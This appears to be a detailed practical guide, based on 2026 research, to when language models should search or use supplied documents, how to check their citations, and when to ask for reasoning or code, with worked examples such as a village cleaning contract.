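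Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already know a subject well and helps those that don't, but their results fit this only loosely. In the main experiment, at the same low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet's typical percentage error was 79.6%, worse than GPT-5.2's 70.6%, yet search made Claude less accurate. The models may instead have found figures for a similar group or a different definition and moved their estimates towards them. That would resemble the mariners case, but the experiment did not test for it. The researchers call the search results preliminary, and with so few questions the exact percentages mean little. The results do not contradict the news study, where a published page contained each answer.

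Some questions have no answer for a search to find. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) mixed ordinary questions with ones about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), ones with false assumptions ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and ones with missing details ("What is the capital of Georgia?", the country or the US state). The right response to the last three kinds is to decline, correct the question or ask what the user means.

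Across nine models from 2024 and 2025, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models handled correctly fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. So the evidence that search makes capable models less willing to decline is weaker than the overall average suggests. Still, search didn't solve the problem, as the models responded correctly to questions with missing details only 22% of the time with search and 28% without.

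When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search more often, most of the gain in accuracy came with the first search. Accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, but the model kept getting worse at declining to answer.

### Calculating whether retrieval pays

These results follow from a simple balance. Retrieval can correct answers that the model would have got wrong, and it can spoil answers that the model would have got right. Let u be the share of questions that the model can't answer alone, g the percentage points of accuracy that retrieval adds on those questions, and l the points that it takes away on the rest. Then

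net effect = u × g − (1 − u) × l

The formula comes from *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, March 2026), which studied models small enough to run on modest hardware. Pandey first asked each model questions without supplying any text and sorted the questions into known and unknown. The models then answered them again with Wikipedia passages in the context.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, knew 18.5% of the answers and so lacked the other 81.5%. With passages from an ordinary retrieval system, it answered 8.0% of the unknown questions correctly. However, it now got 51.2% of the known ones wrong. The net effect was

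0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = about −3 percentage points

Retrieval made the model less accurate overall, even though it had failed on four questions out of five without help.

Gains and losses are equal when the share of questions the model doesn't know is u = l / (g + l). For this model, that is 51.2 / 59.2, or about 86%, so retrieval would help overall only if the model knew fewer than about one in seven of the questions. Better passages lower the threshold. When Pandey supplied passages that were certain to contain the answer, the gain rose to 14.6 points and the loss fell to 41.6, which lowers the break-even share to 74%. Retrieval then produced a net gain of 4.2 points.

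The models often ignored the passages or were distracted by them. Even when the prompt contained the answer, Qwen2.5-7B failed on about 85% of the questions whose answers it hadn't known. Telling a smaller model, with 3 billion weights, that it could rely on its own knowledge hardly helped. It scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% when told to use the passages, and 19.5% with no passages.

Several features of the test make the result look worse than it would in a modern chat product. Pandey compressed the models' weights to four bits to fit them on a free graphics processor. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five retrieved passages contained the answer for only about 16% of the questions. The scoring also required an exact match, so a full sentence naming Canberra as Australia's capital counted as wrong. Some of the "lost" answers may have been correct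 but longer than the scoring allowed.

Tests of larger models with live web search give a better idea of what most users can expect. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 people, things and other subjects from real chats, once without search and once with a compulsory search. They also calculated the score each model would have reached if someone had always picked the better of its two answers. Subtracting the score without search from this best possible score gives the total gain from searches that helped, and subtracting the score with compulsory search gives the total loss from searches that hurt.

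The table compares these results with Pandey's. The comparison is rough because the scores measure different things. Wu and colleagues' scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and type of retrieval | Points gained | Points lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary passages | 6.5 | 9.5 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passages that contain the answer | 11.9 | 7.7 | +4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, web search | 20 | 5 | +15 |
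| GPT-5.5, web search | 9 | 8 | +1 |

GPT-5.5's total loss looks similar to Qwen2.5-7B's, but GPT-5.5 had far more good answers that search could make worse. Averaged over the 61% of questions where search brought no gain, GPT-5.5 lost about 13 points per question, compared with 51 points per known question for Qwen2.5-7B. Even 13 is probably too high, because a model's answers vary in quality by chance, and picking the better of two answers counts that variation as a gain or loss from search. The net effect is less sensitive to this variation.

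Applying the 86% threshold to a leading model would therefore be a mistake, but search can still make good answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B gained a lot from search overall, yet search lowered the factuality of 32% of the answers that had been good without it, while improving 44% of those that had needed help.

GPT-5.5's small net gain is due as much to the questions as to the model. It already scored 85 out of 100 on these subjects without search, so it had little room to improve. On questions about the day's news, u is much larger, and the same kind of model can gain dozens of points. A user can apply the formula without knowing g and l exactly, usually just by asking whether the model is likely to lack the fact and whether a page is likely to contain it.

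The user's judgement can help, because models don't choose well which questions to search for. When GPT-5.5 could decide whether to search, it did so for 32% of the subjects, fairly close to the 39% for which search would have helped. Yet it scored 85, the same as with no search, so it must often have searched for the wrong ones. Mistral 3.1, an open model with 24 billion weights, never searched, although requiring it to search raised its score from 70 to 83.

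### When to search and when not to

The model should always search for recent events, including those shortly before its knowledge cutoff, and for facts that change, such as prices, opening hours, laws, software versions and the names of office-holders. If the product doesn't search on its own, the user should tell it to.

Local and obscure facts are also worth searching for if they are online. Chat products turn a prompt into a few short queries, so it helps to include details that identify the right page. The village treasurer who wants the library's opening date should name the village, district and country. If the first search finds the wrong place or year, OpenAI recommends asking for another search with a specific source, date or location.

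Search adds little for old and famous facts. A model that already knows when the Berlin Wall fell can't give a more accurate answer by looking it up, though a search may still be worthwhile if the user needs a source to cite. Rewriting, translating or summarising text already in the context rarely needs a search either. Confidential material is a further reason to turn search off, since the product may send queries based on the conversation to outside search companies.

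Search is more likely to do harm when the question rests on a false assumption, leaves out something essential or asks for an estimate that nobody has published. In the first two cases, it is better to correct the question before searching. For an unpublished estimate, a user can ask with and without search, and treat a large difference as a sign that neither number is reliable. People who run a small model on their own computer have the most reason to be careful, and should compare its answers with and without retrieval on a few dozen of their own questions before leaving retrieval on for everything.

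## Supplying documents and keeping the answer tied to them

A user who already has the right document can put its text in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to search for it. The model can then copy a name or figure from its context instead of recalling it. This can help even with text that the model saw in training. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) tested Pythia-12B, an old, small model whose training data is public. The model's answers became more accurate when the prompt included a relevant document from that data.

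A model can still overlook the text it is given, rely instead on what it learned in training, or add something the text doesn't say. The usual way to reduce these errors is to choose which passages to include and where to put them in the prompt, tell the model to answer from them, have it quote before it concludes, allow "not in the documents" as an answer, and ask for a source for each claim. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but others rest only on a provider's advice.

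### How much text to supply, and where

Models now accept very long prompts, but attaching everything can make the relevant passage harder to find. The attention mechanism has to pick out the relevant tokens from all the others, and a longer context usually contains more passages that resemble the right one.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested how the length of the supplied documents affects the answers of 35 open models. A program generated the documents from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions asked about things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer had to be invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other strong models to 5 to 7%. The rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 it exceeded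 10% for every model tested. Ordinary mistakes also increased. GLM 4.5, an open Chinese model, answered about 97% of all questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 87% at 128,000.

Roig tested only 11 of the models at 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.5, one of the models that fabricated least at 32,000, was not among them, so the change of models may explain part of the increase. Roig also tested none of the leading closed models. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact rates.

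The kind of extra text matters as well as the amount. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varies the share of distracting passages in contexts of 128,000 tokens and finds that the harm is not proportional to that share, so removing half the distracting passages may not remove half the harm. Supplying one chapter, with any definitions, footnotes or annexes it depends on, is better than supplying the whole book. For a question about the village's staff costs, the treasurer needs to supply the page with the table and the note that explains which posts it covers.

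The best-known finding about placement dates from 2023. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) recounts that models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 did best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the context. Their accuracy fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". Those models are outdated, and the figure doesn't show how much position matters today, but researchers still test for the effect. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) hides a sentence at different depths in texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence as well as answer. This reveals when a model gives the right answer without having found the evidence. The study concludes that the main weakness is in finding the evidence rather than reading it.

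It is less clear whether the question should come before or after the documents. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so putting the question first lets the model use it while processing the documents, while putting it last keeps it close to the answer. Repeating a short question in both places adds little text and gives both advantages, but this is an inference from the mechanism, not a test result.

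Each document should also have a label with its title and date, mainly so that a reader can trace a claim to its source. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews an experiment in which labels showing where each passage came from raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6 points.

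### Instructions that keep the answer close to the text

The instruction "Answer only from the documents below" makes a model more likely to repeat what the documents say, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training. The instruction may have little effect on a small model, as in Pandey's test.

The instruction should make clear whether the user wants to know what the document says or what is true now. Huang gives the example of a passage naming the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the user wants to know who holds the office today. Asking "Who chairs the council according to these minutes?" avoids the ambiguity.

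For documents longer than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends having Claude extract word-for-word quotes before it does the task. The model can then base its conclusion on a few sentences that appear shortly before the answer. The user can also search the document for a quote, and an invented one will produce no match. It is plausible that quoting first helps, but Anthropic's advice is the only support for it.

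Quoting first may be less useful for short texts, since a user can read 300 words in a minute or two. In 2024, Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations* also warned that Claude was more likely to invent quotes from documents under 300 words, though that warning concerned older models.

The prompt should also allow the model to answer that the documents don't contain the information. Otherwise the question makes a specific answer likely, and Roig's results show that models invent such answers even when the documents are in the prompt. Anthropic says that permission to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information", and suggests giving Claude a sentence to use when a report lacks the necessary information. For the size of this reduction, too, the only source is the provider's advice.

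The last step is to ask for a source for each claim, preferably a page or clause number. This makes checking quicker but doesn't guarantee that the claim came from that source, because the model writes references the same way it writes any other text. Developers can use a more dependable method, Anthropic's built-in citations. Software extracts the cited text, so every citation leads to a real passage in the supplied documents, though the passage may not support the sentence that cites it. In Anthropic's internal tests, this feature improved recall accuracy by up to 15% over most custom set-ups.

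### Citations that don't support the claim

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any excerpt returned the original article among the first three results. Yet the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 citations led to error pages.

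The researchers ran each query only once, some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, and few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt. The companies have since replaced many of the models. The test also measured whether a tool could find and name a source, not whether a source supports a claim.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined the second question. AI Overviews are the generated summaries that appear above Google's search results. In March and April 2026, the researchers collected 7,583 of them by sending trending searches to Google. A language model split the summaries into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the pages that its summary cited. For 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine, the pages didn't provide consistent support:

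| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% |

In one case, a summary said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said the mission would only loop around it. More credible sources didn't solve the problem, because a source's credibility had little to do with how faithfully the summary represented it.

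The 11% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers couldn't read cited posts and videos on social media, and some weather figures had changed before they fetched the pages. If social media did support every failed claim in the summaries that cited it, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The automated checker seems reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they examined.

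A later study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker support. The researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% made a factual claim without a citation. One summary included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

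Xu and colleagues had found consistent support for 94.8% of health claims. Several differences between the studies may explain the gap. Xu and colleagues used popular searches, while half of Agnoli and colleagues' questions were 31 words or longer. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page cited in the summary, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages cited for each statement. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier was also less accurate, matching human judgments on 81 of 100 statements. They corrected for its errors, but 56.7% remains a rough estimate.

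An unsupported statement may still be true. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between a summary's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar result from the start-up Oumi, which analyzed 4,326 searches. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers that could not be verified from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Google says the study has "serious holes". Agnoli and colleagues also used a classifier from Oumi, so the two results are not fully independent.

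A citation is useful only if the user opens the source and finds the claim there. For a question that matters, the user can copy the relevant passage and the sentence that cites it into a new prompt, and ask whether the passage supports the sentence as written.

### When the text contradicts the model's memory

When a supplied text contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow either one. In a 2021 study, models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time when researchers had only replaced a name in the passage. In a 2024 study, models followed fluent but false texts 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Those studies used older models, but the paper also reports a test of GPT-5.2. On tasks that called for the model's own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly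 plausible text contradicted that knowledge. A convincing but wrong document can therefore do at least as much harm as a correct one that the model ignores.

In 2024 experiments described by Augenstein, models were least likely to follow supplied text on facts that change over time, yet such a change is often the reason for supplying a document. Research on model internals offers no simple rule for predicting whether a model will follow the document or what it learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work finding that some attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, push the answer towards the supplied text and others towards what the model learned in training, but that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

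If the document should override what the model learned in training, the user can say so in the prompt and give a reason, for example that the attached rules replaced the old ones in May 2026. It also helps to ask the model to quote the sentence that contains the new value. The model may still use the old value, but a missing or mismatched quote will show the user that something went wrong.

### Impossible numbers from a convincing source

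Models often follow plausible text, so how well they judge a source matters. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on an invented workplace chat. Four sources gave conflicting estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and the model had to choose one figure. The researchers varied how one source supported its estimate.

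In one version, the source described a reasonable method but reported an impossible result: a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size would normally give an interval of 3 or 4 points. To measure the source's influence, the researchers calculated

influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the source's figure and c is the average of the others. If the others say 82% and the source says 49%, a model that answers 65.5% has given the source an influence of 0.5.

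When no other source agreed with it, the source had an average influence on Opus 4.5 of 0.68 when its statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. GPT-5.4 did slightly better, at 0.58 and 0.48. Across the six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

When shown the claim alone, all six models identified the narrow interval as a problem in at least 95% of trials, though they rarely caught a subtler error in a p-value. In the group chat, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in its written reasoning 29% of the time, and in about half of those cases it still endorsed the source.

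Pradhan and Goley then told the models to check that each source's statistics were consistent. They conclude that such prompts produce general scepticism, because the models also trusted valid statistics less. The results for Opus 4.5 are a little more encouraging, since the prompt reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. For Sonnet 4.5, the reductions were similar, at 0.15 and 0.17 respectively.

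A user who needs to combine several reports should therefore have the model check the important numbers in each one separately, before it sees the others. The user should ask for the exact inconsistency and a calculation that shows it. When the models reviewed single claims, they also criticised every valid claim, so a vague objection is weak evidence of an error.

### When part of the evidence is missing

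Some questions require a chain of facts, each depending on the one before. To name the mayor of the town where a novel's author was born, a model needs the author, then the birthplace, then the mayor. If the documents contain only some of these facts, the model may supply the rest from memory, and one well-sourced step can make the whole answer look better supported than it is.

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) tested whether partial evidence makes this worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 160 three-step questions using retrieved passages, then answered them again with one, two or all three of the intermediate facts added to the prompt. Lathkar had divided the questions into 99 where a more elaborate retrieval system gave a better answer and 61 where it did not. A program scored how confident each answer sounded, based on its hedging phrases and specific names.

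The reported figure is the probability that a random answer from the first group sounds more confident than one from the second. At 0.5, confidence doesn't help identify which questions needed better retrieval. Above 0.5, the answers to those questions tend to sound more confident than the others.

| Facts added to the retrieved passages | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.613 |
| One | 0.656 |
| Two | 0.595 |
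| All three | 0.536 |

Lathkar concludes that one confirmed fact increases confident errors by committing the model to completing the chain from memory. But 0.613 and 0.656 are not error rates. The two groups also stayed the same even if an added fact corrected a wrong answer.

The rise is small and fragile. With so few questions, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, roughly the size of the rise, although reusing the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. When Lathkar rescored the same answers with a fuller measure of confidence, the figure fell from 0.616 to 0.589. The figure did not rise for two-step or four-step questions, or for Llama-3.1-8B. Without retrieved passages, adding one fact to Sonnet's prompt lowered the figure.

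The result for all three facts is more robust, since the figure was close to 0.5 for both Claude models tested, Sonnet and Haiku, with either measure of confidence. For multi-step questions, it makes sense to list the facts needed and ask for a source for each. Lathkar also tried telling GPT-4o how many of the facts it had and asking it to express uncertainty about the rest. The reported improvement, from 0.656 to 0.538, compares Claude's figure with GPT-4o's. Without the instruction, GPT-4o's figure was 0.564, so the benefit may be small.

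### Finding out what went wrong

A wrong answer from documents can have four causes, and they need different remedies. A useful test is to find the correct passage, check it, and ask the question again with only that passage in a new chat, because the old chat still has the wrong answer in its context.

| Cause | How it shows | Answer with only the verified passage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right passage was never fetched | The supplied text doesn't contain it | Correct | Search again or attach the page |
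| The model overlooked it in a long context | The supplied text contains it, but the answer uses something else | Correct | Supply less text and ask for quotes first |
| Memory overrode it | The answer is a familiar or outdated value that the text doesn't give | Still wrong | Say which source has authority and ask for its exact words |
| The model filled a gap between passages | Each part has a source, but the link between them has none | Still unsupported until the missing link is added | Supply the link or accept "not in the documents" |

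The test gives the same result for the first two causes, so the user also has to look for the passage in the original text. This is a good place to start, since most of the errors in the BBC news test came from the search. If a chat product fetched the text itself, the user may see only links and have to open them to read it.

Huang describes two further checks. The first is to replace the passage with a plausible false version. If the treasurer changes a figure in the report from 41,000 to 43,000 euros and the answer changes with it, the model is reading the report; if not, the answer probably comes from memory. The second is to move the passage within an otherwise identical prompt, which shows whether its position affects the answer. Answers vary by chance, so each version needs a few runs.

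### A short contract, before and after

Suppose the treasurer pastes this contract into a chat:

> 1. The firm cleans the village library twice a week from 1 March 2026, for 640 euros a month.
> 2. The village pays each invoice within 30 days. Schedule B sets the interest on late payments.
> 3. Either party may end this contract with 45 days' written notice, but not before 1 March 2027.

The prompt reads, "How much notice do we have to give, and what interest do we owe if we pay late?" The model replies that the village must give 30 days' notice and pay late interest at 8 percentage points above the European Central Bank's reference rate.

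Both parts are wrong or unsupported, for different reasons. The notice period is in the prompt, and the contract is far too short to cause long-context problems. But 30 days is a common notice period, and the number also appears in clause 2. To test which of these caused the error, the treasurer can paste clause 3 alone into a new chat. If the model now says 45 days, it probably confused the two clauses. If it still says 30, it more likely relied on what it learned in training.

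The interest rate is a filled gap. The contract leaves the rate to Schedule B, which the treasurer didn't attach. The model's figure matches the usual statutory rate for late commercial payments in the European Union, so it sounds right, but Schedule B may set a different one. No wording can recover that rate from the three clauses. The revised prompt asks the model to report the gap:

> Answer only from the cleaning contract below. (The three clauses follow here.)
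>
> For each question, give the clause number and quote the words that decide the answer. Then answer in one sentence. If the contract refers to a document that is not included, name that document. If a term is missing, do not fill it in with a usual or statutory one.
>
> 1. How much notice must the village give, and what is the earliest date the contract can end?
> 2. What interest does the village owe if it pays late?

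A good answer now gives 45 days and 1 March 2027, both from clause 3, and says that Schedule B is missing. The treasurer should compare the copied words with the clause, especially as the contract is well under 300 words, and then attach the schedule. The contract doesn't state the last day for giving notice if the village wants to leave on the earliest date, so the model would have to calculate it by counting back 45 days from 1 March 2027 to 15 January.

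## Deciding when to ask for reasoning

The cleaning contract doesn't state the last day for giving notice, so a model has to count back from a date it has read. It is more likely to get the right day if it writes out the steps. But reasoning takes time and tokens, and it makes answers worse on some tasks. Most leading models now reason without being asked, so the user usually has to decide how much reasoning to allow and whether a calculator or a search would work better.

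### What the user can set

A user can influence a model's reasoning through its thinking mode, its effort setting and the wording of the prompt. Thinking mode is the least flexible of these, because several leading models no longer allow anyone to turn it off. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking* and OpenAI's developer documentation gave these options:

| Model | Can a developer turn reasoning off? |
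|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Nearly, at high effort or below (short updates between tool calls remain) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes, though OpenAI sets it to medium effort by default |

These settings are for developers, and chat apps have their own menus. Even with thinking on, Claude may answer a simple factual question directly and reason only when the request is more complex, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

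The effort setting affects how likely a model is to reason and how deeply. Claude's levels run from low to max. Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort and almost always thinks at high effort. OpenAI recommends low effort for drafting and data analysis, medium for research and spreadsheets, and high for hard reasoning and complex debugging. It advises developers to move up a level only if their own tests show a clear benefit. A request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which developers pay for even if they never see them.

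Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the effort level changes how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before checking with the user, as well as how much it reasons. If an answer improves at higher effort, the extra reading may have helped more than the extra reasoning.

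Users can also ask for more or less reasoning in the prompt. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message that needs it, and "Answer directly without deliberating" to one that doesn't. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording, and recommends the effort setting as the main way to control how deeply Claude thinks. OpenAI advises users of reasoning models to state the goal, the constraints and the output format without prescribing every step.

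Several recent Claude models may refuse when a user asks them to include their internal reasoning in the answer. A user who wants something to check is better off asking for a worked solution. In Anthropic's example, the user asks only for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and Claude's answer still sets out the method. A worked solution is useful even if the model reached the answer another way, because the user can check each line.

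### From a prompt to a built-in habit

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models solved more arithmetic and logic problems if the prompt contained examples with the steps written out. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. Other researchers soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt often had a similar effect. Developers then trained models to write out the steps unprompted, partly by rewarding reasoning that ended in correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early example of such a model.

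By June 2025, the phrase "Think step by step" had lost much of its value in prompts. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three prompts. One prompt included the phrase, another asked for an answer without any explanation or thinking, and the third gave no instruction.

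Asking for steps raised average accuracy by 4.4 to 13.5 percentage points over forbidding them in the five models without built-in reasoning, which are now mainly of historical interest. The smallest gain, for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. When given neither instruction, many models wrote out some steps anyway, and asking made little difference for those models. Part of the measured gain therefore came from the harm done by forbidding steps.

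Asking for steps also made some models less consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 20 more of the 198 questions correctly in all 25 trials, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 34 fewer. A model's average accuracy can rise while the number of questions it always gets right falls. Suppose a model gets one question right in all 25 trials and another in only 5. If writing out steps changes these to 24 and 15, its average rises from 60% to 78%, but it now gets neither question right every time.

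The phrase barely helped the three models with built-in reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while responses took 20 to 80% longer. The phrase probably helps current models no more than it helped these three, since most current models reason by default.

Asking for reasoning can still matter when thinking is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking on, off, and off with the phrase "Think step by step" added. They measured how often responses showed a step of inference before the answer. With thinking off, most models answered yes/no questions without showing any working. Adding the phrase brought the working back for many of them, although GPT-5.4 still gave mostly bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On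 mathematics problems, the models wrote out their working even without the phrase. A user who has turned thinking off for speed can therefore try the phrase on a single harder question.

### Where reasoning helps and where it doesn't

The best way to test whether thinking helps is to run the same model with it on and off. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small open models on 60 problems from an American mathematics competition and the 198 science questions that Meincke and colleagues used. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) used 100 brainteasers that people find easy. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested operations on the letters of a word, such as recognising a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions.

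| Task | Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 36.7% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-32B | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Graduate science questions | Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| Graduate science questions | Qwen3-32B | 53.5% | 61.1% |
| Brainteasers | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Brainteasers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |
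| Palindromes, no examples in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Palindromes, four examples in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking about doubled both models' scores in mathematics. The smaller model with thinking also beat the larger one without it, so on these problems thinking was worth more than four times as many weights. This is what the mechanism predicts, because a competition problem usually needs a chain of results. The gains on the science questions were smaller. Some of those need a long calculation, but others depend mainly on knowing the right fact or principle. (Reasoning can sometimes help a model recall a fact too, but that is a different effect.)

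Planning and multi-step deduction have the same structure as the mathematics problems. To schedule five deliveries with one van, a model has to work out when the second delivery ends before it can place the third. As a rough test, if a careful person would need to write something down on the way to the answer, the user should leave thinking on, or ask for the steps if thinking is off.

Counting letters is a less obvious case. A model receives a word as tokens rather than letters, so it can't count the letters directly, but spelling the word out gives it separate letters to count. When the prompt contained no examples, models without thinking counted correctly for 97.7% of English words that form a single token, but for only 46.2% of words split into six or more. With thinking, the figures were 100% and 75%. These results come from different mixes of models, so thinking may not explain the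 whole difference.

### When one insight decides the answer

The brainteasers need a different kind of step. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car when the rental agency is just across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there. A model that starts by comparing distances can write a long, tidy argument for walking. On visual puzzles, *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models rarely corrected an early mistake in their reasoning and instead made up evidence for it.

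Tang reports large differences between the 20 categories of brainteaser. Thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 33.3 points on questions about what a speaker really wants, and lowered GPT-5.4's by 26.7 points on everyday physics. Tang concludes that reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct first answer. However, each category has only five questions. The paper mentions ten runs per question, but its total of 300 answers per model means there were three, which also fits the published percentages. With three runs, GPT-5.4's 26.7-point fall is a difference of four answers out of 15.

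The overall gains from thinking are also small, at ten answers out of 300 for GPT-5.4 and nine for Opus 4.6. Translating the questions into Chinese raised Opus 4.6's score without thinking by 6 points, twice the gain from thinking in English. BrainBench is therefore weak evidence that thinking lowers accuracy on any particular kind of question. It better supports the claim that thinking doesn't reliably fix a wrong starting assumption, since Opus 4.6 still got about a fifth of the answers wrong with thinking on. For such questions, it may help more to state the overlooked condition in the prompt, for example that the car must be back at the agency by noon.

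### Simple lookups and near-perfect tasks

A model has little to work out if the answer is a single sentence in the supplied text. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) tested this with German sourcebooks for the role-playing game *The Dark Eye*. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had almost no knowledge of the game's fictional world, so it had to rely on retrieved passages.

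The researchers tested a model on 585 questions that a single passage could answer, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 5. Answers without reasoning averaged 3.90, higher than with any form of reasoning the researchers tried. Answers with the model's normal reasoning, in English, averaged 3.72. The researchers also wrote 30 questions that required several passages, and three human experts rated those answers, which averaged 2.78 without reasoning and 3.01 with it.

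The first result is partly due to the automated judge, which penalised details that seemed unsupported. This put longer answers at a disadvantage, and the answers without reasoning were the shortest. The second result rests on only 30 questions, and the experts often disagreed. Hauck and colleagues suggest turning reasoning on only when a question needs several passages, but their data don't show where the threshold lies. The safer conclusion is that turning reasoning off does little harm on a single lookup. The treasurer could have the model quote the notice period from clause 3 with reasoning off, then turn it on to work out the last day to give notice.

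The palindrome results in the table are harder to explain. Larni and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B 800 strings under each condition, so the 6.6-point loss from thinking when the prompt included four examples is unlikely to be chance. Most of the loss came from real palindromes. The model recognised 91% of them without thinking and 77% with it. The researchers suggest that reasoning interferes with a task the model already does well. But the model also scored 91.9% without examples, and thinking helped there. Gemma4-31B scored about the same in both modes on the four easiest tasks, where it had little room to improve. So near-perfect performance is a good reason not to ask for more reasoning, but it doesn't mean reasoning will do harm.

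### When to use code instead

Even when a model writes out its steps, each one can go wrong. Suppose the treasurer's bank adds interest every month instead of every year. At an annual rate of 3.7%, the balance after eleven years is

8,000 × (1 + 0.037/12)¹³² = 12,010.91 euros

A program can evaluate the whole formula in one line, while a model that writes out every monthly balance has to get 132 multiplications right. If it had a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, and the errors were independent, the final balance would have a 0.999¹³², or about 88%, chance of being correct.

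Reasoning is still useful for setting up the calculation. The model has to work out that it should divide the annual rate by 12 and that eleven years contain 132 months. Code will return a precise answer even if the formula is wrong, so the user should ask to see the formula with the numbers filled in, for example with "Write and run code for this, and show me the formula you used." If the product can't run code, the user can ask for the formula alone and enter it into a calculator or spreadsheet.

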